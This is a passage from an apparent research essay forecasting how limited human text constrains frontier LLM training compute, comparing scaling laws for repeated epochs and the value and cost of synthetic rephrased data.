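| 40 trillion | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 300 trillion | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

For a sparse frontier model, 60 is a better default than 20, which lowers the central limit from 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest value in the table is less than twice the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta spent on its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The highest value is about 420 times the lowest, a gap of more than four years at fourfold annual growth. Uncertainty about U accounts for roughly two-thirds of that gap, so better evidence on the supply of text would improve a forecast more than another scaling-law fit.

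### What a run loses by using less text

Loss changes slowly around the optimum, so a run that passes the limit does not suddenly get much worse. Czech and colleagues calculated that using 60% more tokens than optimal at Llama 3's scale wastes only 6.5% of the training compute.

Training on too few tokens also does little harm at first. Suppose a developer has four times the compute of the one-pass limit. An optimal run would use twice the available text, but the developer could instead train a model twice the optimal size on the existing text, without repeating any of it. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, this raises the reducible part of the loss, the part above the floor E, by about 3%. That is equivalent to losing 16% of the compute, which still leaves the equivalent of more than three times the compute of a run that stopped at the limit.

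The penalty then grows quickly. At 16 times the limit, an optimal run would use four times the available text, and a single pass wastes about half the compute. At 100 times, a single pass wastes more than 80% if the formula still holds, which it may well not. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit because the runs' losses were unusually high, and Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula's errors are largest when text and parameters are far out of balance.

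A model twice the optimal size also costs twice as much to serve, while a developer with many users wants to reduce serving costs. A developer short of text could instead choose a less sparse model, which needs fewer tokens but gives up some of the efficiency gained from sparsity. Either choice is tolerable when a run has half the text it needs. When it has a quarter or less, the developer has a strong reason to look for more tokens, and the cheapest option is to reuse text the model has already trained on.

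## How far repeating the same text can go

A second pass over the same text is worth nearly as much as fresh text, but researchers disagree about how quickly later passes lose their value. Under the best-known formula, the repeated tokens in a run fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about 25 epochs. Under a newer formula, this happens after 5 to 11 epochs.

In the formulas below, R is the number of epochs after the first, so a run on U unique tokens processes D = (R + 1) × U tokens.

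### Repeats that gradually lose value

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives the effective data, D′, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U × [1 + R∗ × (1 − e^(−R/R∗))]

R∗ is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses value. The team trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on C4, a filtered web dataset, for up to 1,500 passes over their training data. They fitted R∗ to 182 of these runs and got 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

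With R∗ rounded to 15, four epochs (R = 3) give 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7, times U. The table shows other cases.

| Epochs | Effective data | Value of the last epoch compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 85% |
| 20 | 11.8 U | 29% |
| 40 | 14.9 U | 8% |

The effective data never exceeds 16 times U, however long training continues. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that worthwhile gains continue until about the sixteenth epoch.

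*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* treats excess parameters like repeated tokens, because a model that is already very large for its dataset gains little from more parameters. The constant for excess parameters was only 5.3, lower than the one for repeated tokens, so under this law a developer short of text should spend extra compute mainly on more epochs. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359. The model favoured by the Chinchilla formula, with 8.7 billion parameters and 7.1 epochs, reached 2.376.

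The law's main weakness is that it assumes repeats can become useless but not harmful. In the experiments, loss rose when a run had far too many epochs or parameters. The team removed most of these runs before fitting, reasoning that a developer can always stop training early or use a smaller model. That is sensible practical advice, but as a result the fit contains little information about where the harm begins.

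R∗ also varies a lot between experiments. Lovelace and colleagues got about 8 when they fitted the same formula to their own runs, and 24 when they fitted it to a selection of Muennighoff's runs and re-estimated the other constants. The average repeated token would be worth half a fresh one after about 13 epochs with the first value and 39 with the second.

### Repeats that do harm

Lovelace and colleagues count every repeated token as if it were fresh, then add a separate penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. The simplest version of their law is:

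L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula. The last term, where P is a fitted constant, grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. A fuller version puts exponents on these quantities, and its penalty grows roughly as R to the power 1.7, so it rises faster as R increases.

The team trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Among the runs with repetition, the simple version explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for Muennighoff's formula. The simple version also fitted Muennighoff's own runs better.

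A law that fits past runs well may not give the best model size and number of epochs for a new run, so the team also tested this directly. For a fixed amount of text and compute, they calculated the best values under each law and trained all the resulting models. The last three columns show each model's parameters, epochs and perplexity.

| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
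|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 280 million, 12 epochs: 25.3 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
| 500 million, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 390 million, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

The larger models trained for fewer epochs did better every time. With 500 million tokens, doubling the compute under the other two laws made the results worse, because the extra epochs did more harm than good.

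This is the opposite of the advice to spend extra compute mainly on epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla formula, which Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann's experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, while constants that Lovelace and colleagues re-estimated from those runs explained 99%. With the new constants, Muennighoff's formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs. The reanalysis undermines the general advice, but it doesn't change the measured result that the 6.3-billion-parameter model beat the larger one.

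### Measuring the value of a repeat directly

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by comparing training runs instead of inferring it from a fitted formula. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, with 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and 1 to 16 epochs. For each repeated run, they also trained the same model on the same number of tokens, all fresh. The difference in loss shows how much repetition hurt the model. They then calculated the value of the repeats by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss as the repeated run.

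The cost depended almost entirely on one quantity:

z = R × N/U

The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong write it as (R − 1)N/U, where R is the total number of epochs, including the first, N is the number of parameters, and U is the number of unique tokens. The extra loss was about 0.02 × z^1.07, in bits per byte of text. A model that processes 20 tokens per parameter over four epochs has five unique tokens per parameter and three extra epochs, so z is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.01. That agrees with Muennighoff's finding that four epochs do little harm.

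Heavy repetition looks much worse. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 of the repeated runs with what a single epoch on the same text would have achieved, and 21 of the 80 ended with a higher loss. Muennighoff's formula cannot produce this outcome.

Chai and Xiong define a critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which the repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

critical epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

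Tokens per parameter (D/N) counts all the tokens processed, including repeats. The formula gives between 5 and 6 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, 7 at 60, 9 at 150 and nearly 11 at 300. The number of epochs rises because more unique text per parameter reduces the harm from repeating text faster than it reduces the benefit of using fresh text instead.

The critical count was also close to the point where more compute stopped helping. With a fixed amount of text, the best strategy was to increase model size and epochs together. Loss then stopped falling at 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens and at 5.6 epochs for 1 billion. At that point the runs used about 40 times the compute of the best single-epoch run, a far lower limit than the several thousand times that Muennighoff's team found with 100 million tokens.

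The measurements also disagree, so differences in the formulas cannot explain a gap that large. In Muennighoff's experiments, a 146-million-parameter model with 100 million unique tokens did best at 59 epochs. In Chai and Xiong's, a 127-million-parameter model with ten times as many unique tokens did best at about 15. The training recipe is the most likely reason. Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, two standard methods of reducing overfitting, and they warn that their constants may change with other settings.

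### Whether larger models tolerate fewer epochs

Several studies found that larger models overfit sooner on repeated text, while others found little effect of size or the reverse. Chai and Xiong ran a version of each experimental design and explain most of this conflict by what each design kept fixed as the models grew.

| Kept fixed as the model grows | What happened |
|---|---|
| Unique tokens | The best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion |
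| Unique tokens per parameter | The best number stayed at about 4 on web text |
| Tokens processed per parameter, with half of them from a subset repeated eight times | The cost of repetition fell by a third on web text and a fifth on code between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters |

These results all follow from z, which grows in proportion to the model if U is fixed but hardly changes if U grows with the model. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in experiments on code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. The best number of repeats fell as models got larger when the training budget was fixed, but rose slightly when the budget grew in proportion to the model.

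Frontier models keep growing while the supply of text is almost fixed, so the first row of the table applies. A number of epochs that worked for a small model may not work for a much larger one trained on the same text.

Some of the disagreement remains. Qin and colleagues found that repeats become less valuable as tokens per parameter increase, whereas Chai and Xiong found that they become more valuable. The teams estimated this value differently, and Qin's team used strong weight decay while Chai and Xiong used none. Nobody has shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

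The critical epoch count also may not stay the same at much larger scales. If a larger model has the same number of epochs and tokens per parameter, z stays the same, and so does the penalty from repetition. But the benefit of fresh text shrinks as models and datasets grow, so repeats should be worth less once the same penalty is subtracted.

Chai and Xiong saw no such decline, but embeddings, which store the vocabulary, made up more than half of the parameters in their smallest model and only 15% in their largest. Embeddings count towards z, so as models grew, the falling share reduced the harm from repetition by about as much as the benefit of fresh text declined. In frontier models, embeddings are already a tiny share of the parameters, so that share can barely fall further. Extending the fitted formulas to a model with several trillion parameters therefore gives a critical count of between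 four and five epochs at 150 tokens per parameter, instead of nine.

However, in a separate set of runs on mixed text, Chai and Xiong found that the penalty from repetition at a given z fell quite steeply as model size increased. If that trend continued, large models would tolerate more repetition than the formula predicts.

### Training methods that allow more repetition

Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, which makes memorization harder. The standard setting is 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 cut the penalty by about 97%.

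Strong weight decay also hurts a model trained on unrepeated text, so it helps only under heavy repetition. With 250 million unique tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 was predicted to start outperforming 0.1 at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 170 times the compute needed for one pass over those tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Beyond that point the gain can be large. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best configuration under strong decay reached a perplexity of 16.6, compared with 18.2 under the standard setting. The strong-decay configuration used a model half the size and twice as many epochs.

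Another method is ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Chai and Xiong cite Kim and colleagues' *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (2026) as evidence that with strong weight decay and ensembling, loss can keep falling as models grow, even when the text is fixed. If this holds at the frontier, repetition may have no firm limit, though each improvement would cost more than the last. An ensemble also costs more to serve, since every model in it has to process each request.

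Diffusion language models learn by filling in randomly hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, so each pass over a document gives them a different exercise. Lovelace and colleagues cite *Diffusion Language Models Are Super Data Learners* (Ni and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that how much repetition a model tolerates depends on this choice of training task. A frontier developer would have to adopt a different kind of model to benefit, so results from ordinary language models are weak evidence of how far that developer could take repetition.

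Ordinary models can get some of the same variety if the developer splits the text into tokens differently on each pass. In Chai and Xiong's tests, this reduced loss by 0.15 bits per byte at 16 epochs but increased it slightly at four epochs or fewer. The order of the text matters more. Repeating each portion several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset on each pass, raised loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte.

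### Choosing which text to repeat

Developers rarely repeat everything equally often. For *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text, such as a little German and a lot of English. The best number of repeats for the scarce text rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20, because the fresh, plentiful text limited overfitting. This result is useful for a scarce subject within a large run, but it doesn't justify repeating the entire web 20 times, which would leave no fresh text to mix in.

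The studies conflict on which kinds of text can be repeated most. Chai and Xiong found that results deteriorated fastest with code, which has a narrower and more predictable vocabulary, while books showed no deterioration after 16 epochs. Li and colleagues found that subjects on which models reach a lower loss could be repeated more, with mathematics doing best at about five repeats. The correlation between loss and repeats was strong but came from only four subjects. Li and colleagues also mixed the repeated text with fresh web pages, while Chai and Xiong repeated each source on its own.

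Developers can also filter their text more strictly and repeat what remains. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of their text that a language model trained on Wikipedia found easiest to predict, repeated it about twice, and got better scores on language tasks. Removing duplicates and repeating the remainder four times did not help. They also replaced up to half of the text with Python code without any loss on those tasks. Code can therefore supplement a limited supply of prose, although frontier training sets already include plenty of code.

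More extreme filtering works badly. Sedova and colleagues compared documents in the top 1% by quality score with those between the 90th and 99th percentiles. By the end of training, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the broader selection. The narrower set was better per token, but there was too little of it. Cleaner text also doesn't seem to withstand more repetition. The overfitting penalty changed by only 5% when Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a heavily filtered educational dataset. A developer with a growing compute budget should therefore relax the filters at some point, as Mohri and colleagues also predicted.

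### Whether larger datasets can be repeated more

Muennighoff's formula gives the same number of useful epochs for a small dataset as for the whole web. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* by analyzing linear regression, a much simpler problem than training a language model. They proved that early repeated epochs are each worth almost as much as an epoch of new data, and that this holds for more epochs when the dataset is larger. The number of such epochs grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size in one version of the problem, and as a power of the size in another, where some features are common and most are rare, as words are in natural language.

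They then trained a language model with 300 million parameters on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, for up to 100 epochs. The value of training for K epochs fell to that of 0.75K epochs of fresh text when K reached about 0.80 × log(N) + 5.21, where N here is the dataset size in billions of tokens. For 100 trillion tokens, this would give about 14 epochs if the logarithm is natural, or 9 if it is base 10.

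Every run used a model of the same size, so a larger dataset also meant more unique tokens per parameter, which lowers z and would allow more repetition under Chai and Xiong's law anyway. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the model grows along with the dataset, as it would at the frontier. The logarithmic growth in the theory also depends on a constant learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers normally reduce the learning rate during training, and Yan and colleagues note that this caps the benefit in their simpler version of the problem.

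### How much compute repeated text can absorb

The compute a run can use, 6D²/r, rises with the square of the number of epochs. The table gives the compute for several stopping points, based on the central estimate of 100 trillion unique tokens.

| Tokens per parameter, r | One epoch | Four epochs | Critical epoch count | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP (5.5 epochs) | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
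| 60 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (7 epochs) | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 150 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP (9 epochs) | 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

At 150 tokens per parameter, going from 9 to 20 epochs raises the compute fivefold. At the fourfold annual growth rate, that increase takes a little over a year, so even a large disagreement about epochs has only a moderate effect on timing. The critical count also makes r less important, because a higher r lowers the compute per epoch but allows more epochs.

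None of the three studies makes this estimate, and it extrapolates their laws far beyond the evidence. Nine epochs at 150 tokens per parameter would mean a model with 6 trillion active parameters, about 17,000 times the size of the largest model behind the critical-epoch formula. It would train on roughly 2,000 times as much unique text as any repeated run in those experiments and use more than 100 million times the compute. Muennighoff's largest models were closer to frontier scale but still several hundred times too small.

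Another uncertainty is that the three laws come from dense models, while a ratio of 150 most plausibly describes a mixture-of-experts model. If the inactive experts also help a model memorize its text, z should include the total number of parameters. With one expert in 32 active, that could make z up to about 30 times larger and leave room for far fewer epochs. However, Li and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2026) showing that sparse models benefit from more epochs than dense ones. This may not settle the question for models with trillions of parameters.

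Repetition is still a good use of compute well past the first epoch. Suppose that a nine-epoch run uses 81 times the one-pass compute and that repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, an otherwise optimally balanced run would reach the same loss as an all-fresh run with about 44 times the one-pass compute (slightly more than half as much as the nine-epoch run uses). At four epochs, using Muennighoff's value for repeated tokens, repetition wastes only about 7% of the compute.

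For a forecast, four epochs is a cautious assumption that all three laws broadly support, and the critical epoch count is a reasonable central one. Twenty epochs would probably require much stronger regularization than developers normally use, or a favourable trend with scale that only some of the experiments show. A developer may stop repeating text earlier than any of these laws would predict if rewriting it with a model gives better results for the same money.

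## What synthetic data adds and what it costs

A developer who runs short of text can have a model write more. A rewritten encyclopedia article contains no new facts, but the different wording makes it harder to memorize than an exact repeat, so a model may learn more from it. The most relevant experiments suggest that adding synthetic text helps about as much as having 50% more unique text. Generating it takes little compute if the model that writes it is much smaller than the model that trains on it.

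### Four ways to make it

In rephrasing, the developer gives a generator existing documents and an instruction, such as to rewrite each one as a Wikipedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The developer then filters out bad results and adds the rest to the training set alongside the originals. Because the facts come from the source, a small generator is enough, and almost any web page can be used. This method has produced the largest synthetic datasets. Tramel reports that 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in *Nemotron-CC* (2024), an open dataset from Nvidia, are synthetic. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, which has 486 billion synthetic tokens.

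Developers can also collect seeds, such as topics, keywords or outlines, often from web pages, and use a generator to write a textbook chapter or a story about each. Here the knowledge comes from the generator's parameters, so its errors and gaps end up in the text. Microsoft's Phi models made the approach well known. Their synthetic data grew from about 7 billion tokens for Phi-1 in 2023 to about 400 billion for Phi-4 in 2024. Tramel doubts that the approach can reach trillions of tokens, because nobody can list everything a model should know.

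A computer can check synthetic code and mathematics. A generator writes a program or translates one into another programming language. The developer then runs the program against tests and keeps it if it passes. For mathematics, the generator can write a formal proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. These checks remove many errors that the generator cannot detect itself. They do little for ordinary prose, since no program can check whether an essay on the French Revolution is right.

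Distillation usually involves no new text. A larger model, the teacher, reads the training text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The smaller model, the student, then trains to match those probabilities, which also show it which other words would have been plausible. Each token therefore carries more information, and the student needs fewer of them. (People also use the word for training on text that a stronger model wrote.)

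Distillation helps the largest model in a frontier run much less than it helps smaller ones, because the largest has no larger teacher. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains also run out quickly as the student approaches its teacher's level. An ensemble trained on the same text could serve as the teacher instead, and Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single student recovered most of the ensemble's improvement.

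### Gains over fresh text

The most impressive figures for synthetic data come from comparisons with fresh web text, so they measure how much faster a model learns from synthetic data when text is plentiful. A developer who has run out of fresh text needs a comparison between adding synthetic data and repeating the text they already have.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. At larger data budgets, a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss as web pages alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. However, the web pages were unfiltered, so some of the speed-up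 probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could have done more cheaply.

The same problem affects *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on BeyondWeb's synthetic data needed 23 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. That is a 7.7-fold speed-up, but the synthetic text came from better source pages. The speed-up was 2.7-fold compared with the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, which also came from good pages.

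*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used a more carefully filtered dataset. It compared two 22-billion-parameter models trained at 10²² FLOP, one on fresh text alone and one with 32% of the text replaced by rewrites from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The rewrites lowered the average loss over 16 kinds of text from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. About a third of that improvement came from programming languages, which featured heavily in the rewriter's own training data but not in the fresh text. The loss barely changed on C4, which consists of ordinary web pages.

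The C4 result is more encouraging than it looks. The model did just as well with rewrites in place of a third of the fresh text, so the rewrites must have been roughly as useful for training as the ordinary text they replaced. But the rewriter had trained on 11 trillion tokens, and some of what it learned from them may have ended up in the rewrites.

### Gains over repeated text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, made the closest comparison to the one needed for a forecast. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, with as much compute as it could use. They first tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay to find the lowest loss they could reach by repeating the text. Then they had a separate 8-billion-parameter model rephrase each document up to 32 times and tuned the training again.

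Loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41. Reaching 3.41 through repetition alone would have taken an estimated 1.48 times as much unique text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised that multiple to 1.64. The best method split each document into parts and inserted explanations of how one part leads to the next, which raised it to 1.80.

The 32 versions of a document that produced those gains were together about 18 times as long as the original, so 18 rewritten tokens helped about as much as half an original token. With simple rephrasing, the benefit had levelled off by 32 versions.

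Yu and Xiong (2026) report much larger gains in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They trained models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, each on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They used reinforcement learning to train their generators to write clearly, stay faithful to the source and concentrate on what the model had not yet learned. They measured the gains in effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that would have given the same benchmark scores. Synthetic text gave 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition for the smallest model, 3.7 times as many for the middle one and 3.4 times as many for the largest.

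These multiples do not apply directly to U, because effective tokens already include the benefit of repetition. In a more direct comparison from their results, the 400-million-parameter model scored 47.8% when trained with synthetic text based on 0.4 billion unique tokens, and 47.3% when trained on repeated passes over 1.2 billion unique tokens. In that case, the synthetic text was worth at least tripling U.

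Benchmark scores can overstate the value of synthetic text, though, because much of it is written as questions and answers, like the benchmarks. The 2-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than a model trained entirely on fresh text, but it scored lower on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage (53.9% versus 56.5%).

*BeyondWeb* reports a similarly odd result. A model with 1 billion parameters scored 45.5% after reading 10 billion tokens twice, 46.2% after reading 20 billion fresh tokens once, and 49.2% after reading the 10 billion tokens and a rephrased version of them. Rephrasing raised the score about five times as much as doubling the fresh text. Rewrites are unlikely to contain that much more information than new pages, so the format and the generator's outside knowledge probably explain much of the gain.

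Outside knowledge makes it very hard to apply these results to frontier training. Kim's 8-billion-parameter generator had trained on vastly more text than the 200 million tokens available to the model it generated data for, whereas a frontier developer's generator has trained on the same web text as the model it supplies.

Roberts and colleagues dealt with most of this problem in another set of experiments, where they trained every rewriter from scratch on the same 5 billion tokens as the main model and taught it to rewrite using only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. For main models from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, training on a mix of originals and rewrites beat the best result from repeating the originals alone at every size. The comparison counted the compute used to generate the rewrites but not to train the rewriter. The best share of rewrites rose with the compute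 budget. For the largest model, it was 13% with enough compute for three epochs and 71% with enough for 24. At 71%, the model trained on the originals about five times and on about 58 billion tokens of rewrites.

Yang and colleagues ran the largest test, training a 3-billion-parameter model for a trillion tokens on 50 billion unique tokens. They found pairs of related documents in the training set, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trained a model to write the second document when given the first. They then used that model, rather than an outside generator, to write new documents from the whole set. The generated documents kept the central idea of their sources but built new text around it.

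*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same method, reports that it beat repeating the text 20 times and closed up to 60% of the gap to a model with access to 20 times as much unique text. Under Muennighoff's formula, 20 epochs are worth about 12 times U. If benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective data, closing 60% of the gap between 12 and 20 times U is equivalent to multiplying the unique text by roughly 1.4. If 20 epochs are worth only eight times U, the multiplier is roughly 1.7. These values are close to Kim's, even though the methods and scales are very different.

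Variety seems to matter more than volume. Tramel describes a test in Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 in which training on ten different rephrasings once each worked at least as well as training on one rephrasing ten times. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) increased the amount of synthetic mathematics used to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues report that the gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

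Qin and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion when they compared paraphrasing with repetition in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases had the higher ceiling below about 50 million parameters, and repeats did above about 190 million. They extrapolated their fit to models with at least 7 billion parameters and plenty of text, and predicted that paraphrasing would be ineffective.

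Roberts and colleagues later found that rewrites helped at both 3 billion and 22 billion parameters, which counts against that extrapolation. But the teams measured different things. Qin's team tested models on more text of the kind they had trained on, while Roberts's average gives programming languages and internet forums the same weight as ordinary web pages. Kim's team also tested on the original kind of text and still found a gain at 300 million parameters, perhaps because they tuned the mix and the number of epochs each time. This disagreement is a good reason not to assume a large benefit for frontier models.

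### Model collapse

Some researchers worry that synthetic text will make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a model, then trained several generations of new models, each on data generated by the previous one. Each generation's output replaced the data before it. Rare content gradually disappeared, and the output became increasingly uniform.

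The reason is mostly sampling. A fact that appears in one sentence in a million will probably be missing from a sample of 100,000 sentences. If the fact is missing, a model trained on that sample cannot learn it or pass it on.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the damage comes from discarding the real data. When they kept it and added each generation's synthetic data, the models did not collapse. Accumulating data this way is much closer to what developers do, since they have no reason to delete their old crawls.

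The dispute continued after the reply. Kang and colleagues describe later work by Dohmatob and colleagues, who found signs of collapse in a model with 124 million parameters when as little as 1% of its training data was synthetic. Dohmatob's team expected collapse to be milder in larger models but still present. In the much larger experiments by Kang's team, rephrased text caused no such damage, but mixtures with textbook-style text sometimes did worse than web text alone, as the theory predicts. These experiments covered only one generation. A frontier developer might use each new model to write training text for the next, and nobody has published a test of that at a comparable scale.

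Errors are a more immediate concern. Yu and Xiong used an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model to turn documents into questions and answers, and only 34.8% of the results were faithful to the source. Most of the rest had answers that were wrong or unsupported by the document. Training the model for faithfulness raised the share to 96.1%. The trained model also preserved more of the original text's variety, although its output was still somewhat more predictable than human writing.

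### What generation costs

Writing a token takes about 2G FLOP, where G is the number of active parameters in the generator. For rephrasing, the generator also has to read the source, which takes another 2G per token if the rewrite is as long as the original. Training on the token takes 6N, as with any other token. The cost of generation relative to the whole training run is therefore

generation ÷ training = (4G × s) ÷ (6N × k × v)

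Here, s is the share of training tokens that are synthetic, k is the share of generated text that the developer keeps, and v is chip utilization during generation divided by chip utilization during training. The formula assumes that the model trains on each synthetic token once.

Utilization is usually lower in generation than in training because the model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Processing many documents at once reduces this delay. Tramel estimates that a 3-billion-parameter generator costs $14–35 per billion tokens on Nvidia's H100 chips at his assumed rental price, which implies 6–18% of the chip's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. A reasonable assumption is 10% utilization for generation and 30% for training, so v is one-third.

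Take a run that processes 400 trillion tokens, the equivalent of four epochs over the central estimate of U. At 60 tokens per parameter, the model has 6.7 trillion active parameters and the run takes 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Suppose that 30% of the tokens, or 120 trillion, are rewrites from a generator with 30 billion active parameters:

1. Reading the sources and writing the text takes 4 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.2 × 10¹⁴), or 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
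2. If the developer discards half of the output, this doubles to 2.9 × 10²⁵.
3. At one-third of the utilization, the work occupies the chips for as long as 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training would.

That adds about 0.5% to the cost of the run. The table shows what happens with other generators under the same assumptions.

| Generator's active parameters | Generation cost as a share of training cost |
|---|---|
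| 8 billion | 0.1% |
| 30 billion | 0.5% |
| 600 billion | 11% |
| 6.7 trillion, the same as the trained model | 120% |

Generation becomes a large part of the cost when the generator has more than about a tenth of the trained model's active parameters, and it can with a smaller generator if most of the output fails a check. For example, if a generator one-tenth the size of the model writes proofs from short prompts, only one in 20 passes, and the passing proofs make up 30% of the training tokens, generating them would cost about 60% as much as the training run.

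For small models, the balance between generation and training costs is very different. Tramel calculates that writing 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter generator takes about 15% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens. This excludes reading the sources, discarded text and lower utilization. Under the assumptions above, generation would cost 1.8 times as much as training, although the developer could spread the expense over many models trained on the same dataset.

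A frontier developer can probably keep the generator small for rephrasing. In Kang's tests, an 8-billion-parameter generator produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter generator did no better than the 8-billion one. *BeyondWeb* found little improvement above 3 billion. A model can also outperform the generator that rephrased its training text. Roberts's 22-billion-parameter model achieved a lower loss than its generator on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, but it was only 13 times the generator's size. In the worked example the ratio is over 200, and the larger model may learn little from such a small generator's text beyond what it learns from the originals.

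### Multipliers for U

A forecast can include synthetic data by increasing U by the amount of extra unique text that would have been equally useful, then allowing for repetition as usual. The limits rise with the square of the factor by which U grows. The table uses the central estimate of 100 trillion unique tokens and 60 tokens per parameter.

| Case | Multiplier | One-pass limit | Limit with four epochs |
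|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Central | 1.5 | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| High | 3 | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The low case follows Qin's finding that paraphrases work less well than repeats as models grow. It shouldn't go below 1, because a developer can leave out synthetic text that doesn't help. The central case is close to Kim's result for simple rephrasing and to the rough conversion of Yang's result. The only support for the high case is benchmark scores from the small models of Yu and Xiong. Speed-ups such as 7.7 don't belong in this table because they come from comparisons with fresh text.

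If training compute grows fourfold each year, the central multiplier delays the limits by about seven months and the high one by about 19 months. Synthetic data would have to work much better than it has in published tests to make the supply of human text irrelevant. That could happen in code and mathematics, where automatic checks can supply correct answers that no human wrote down.

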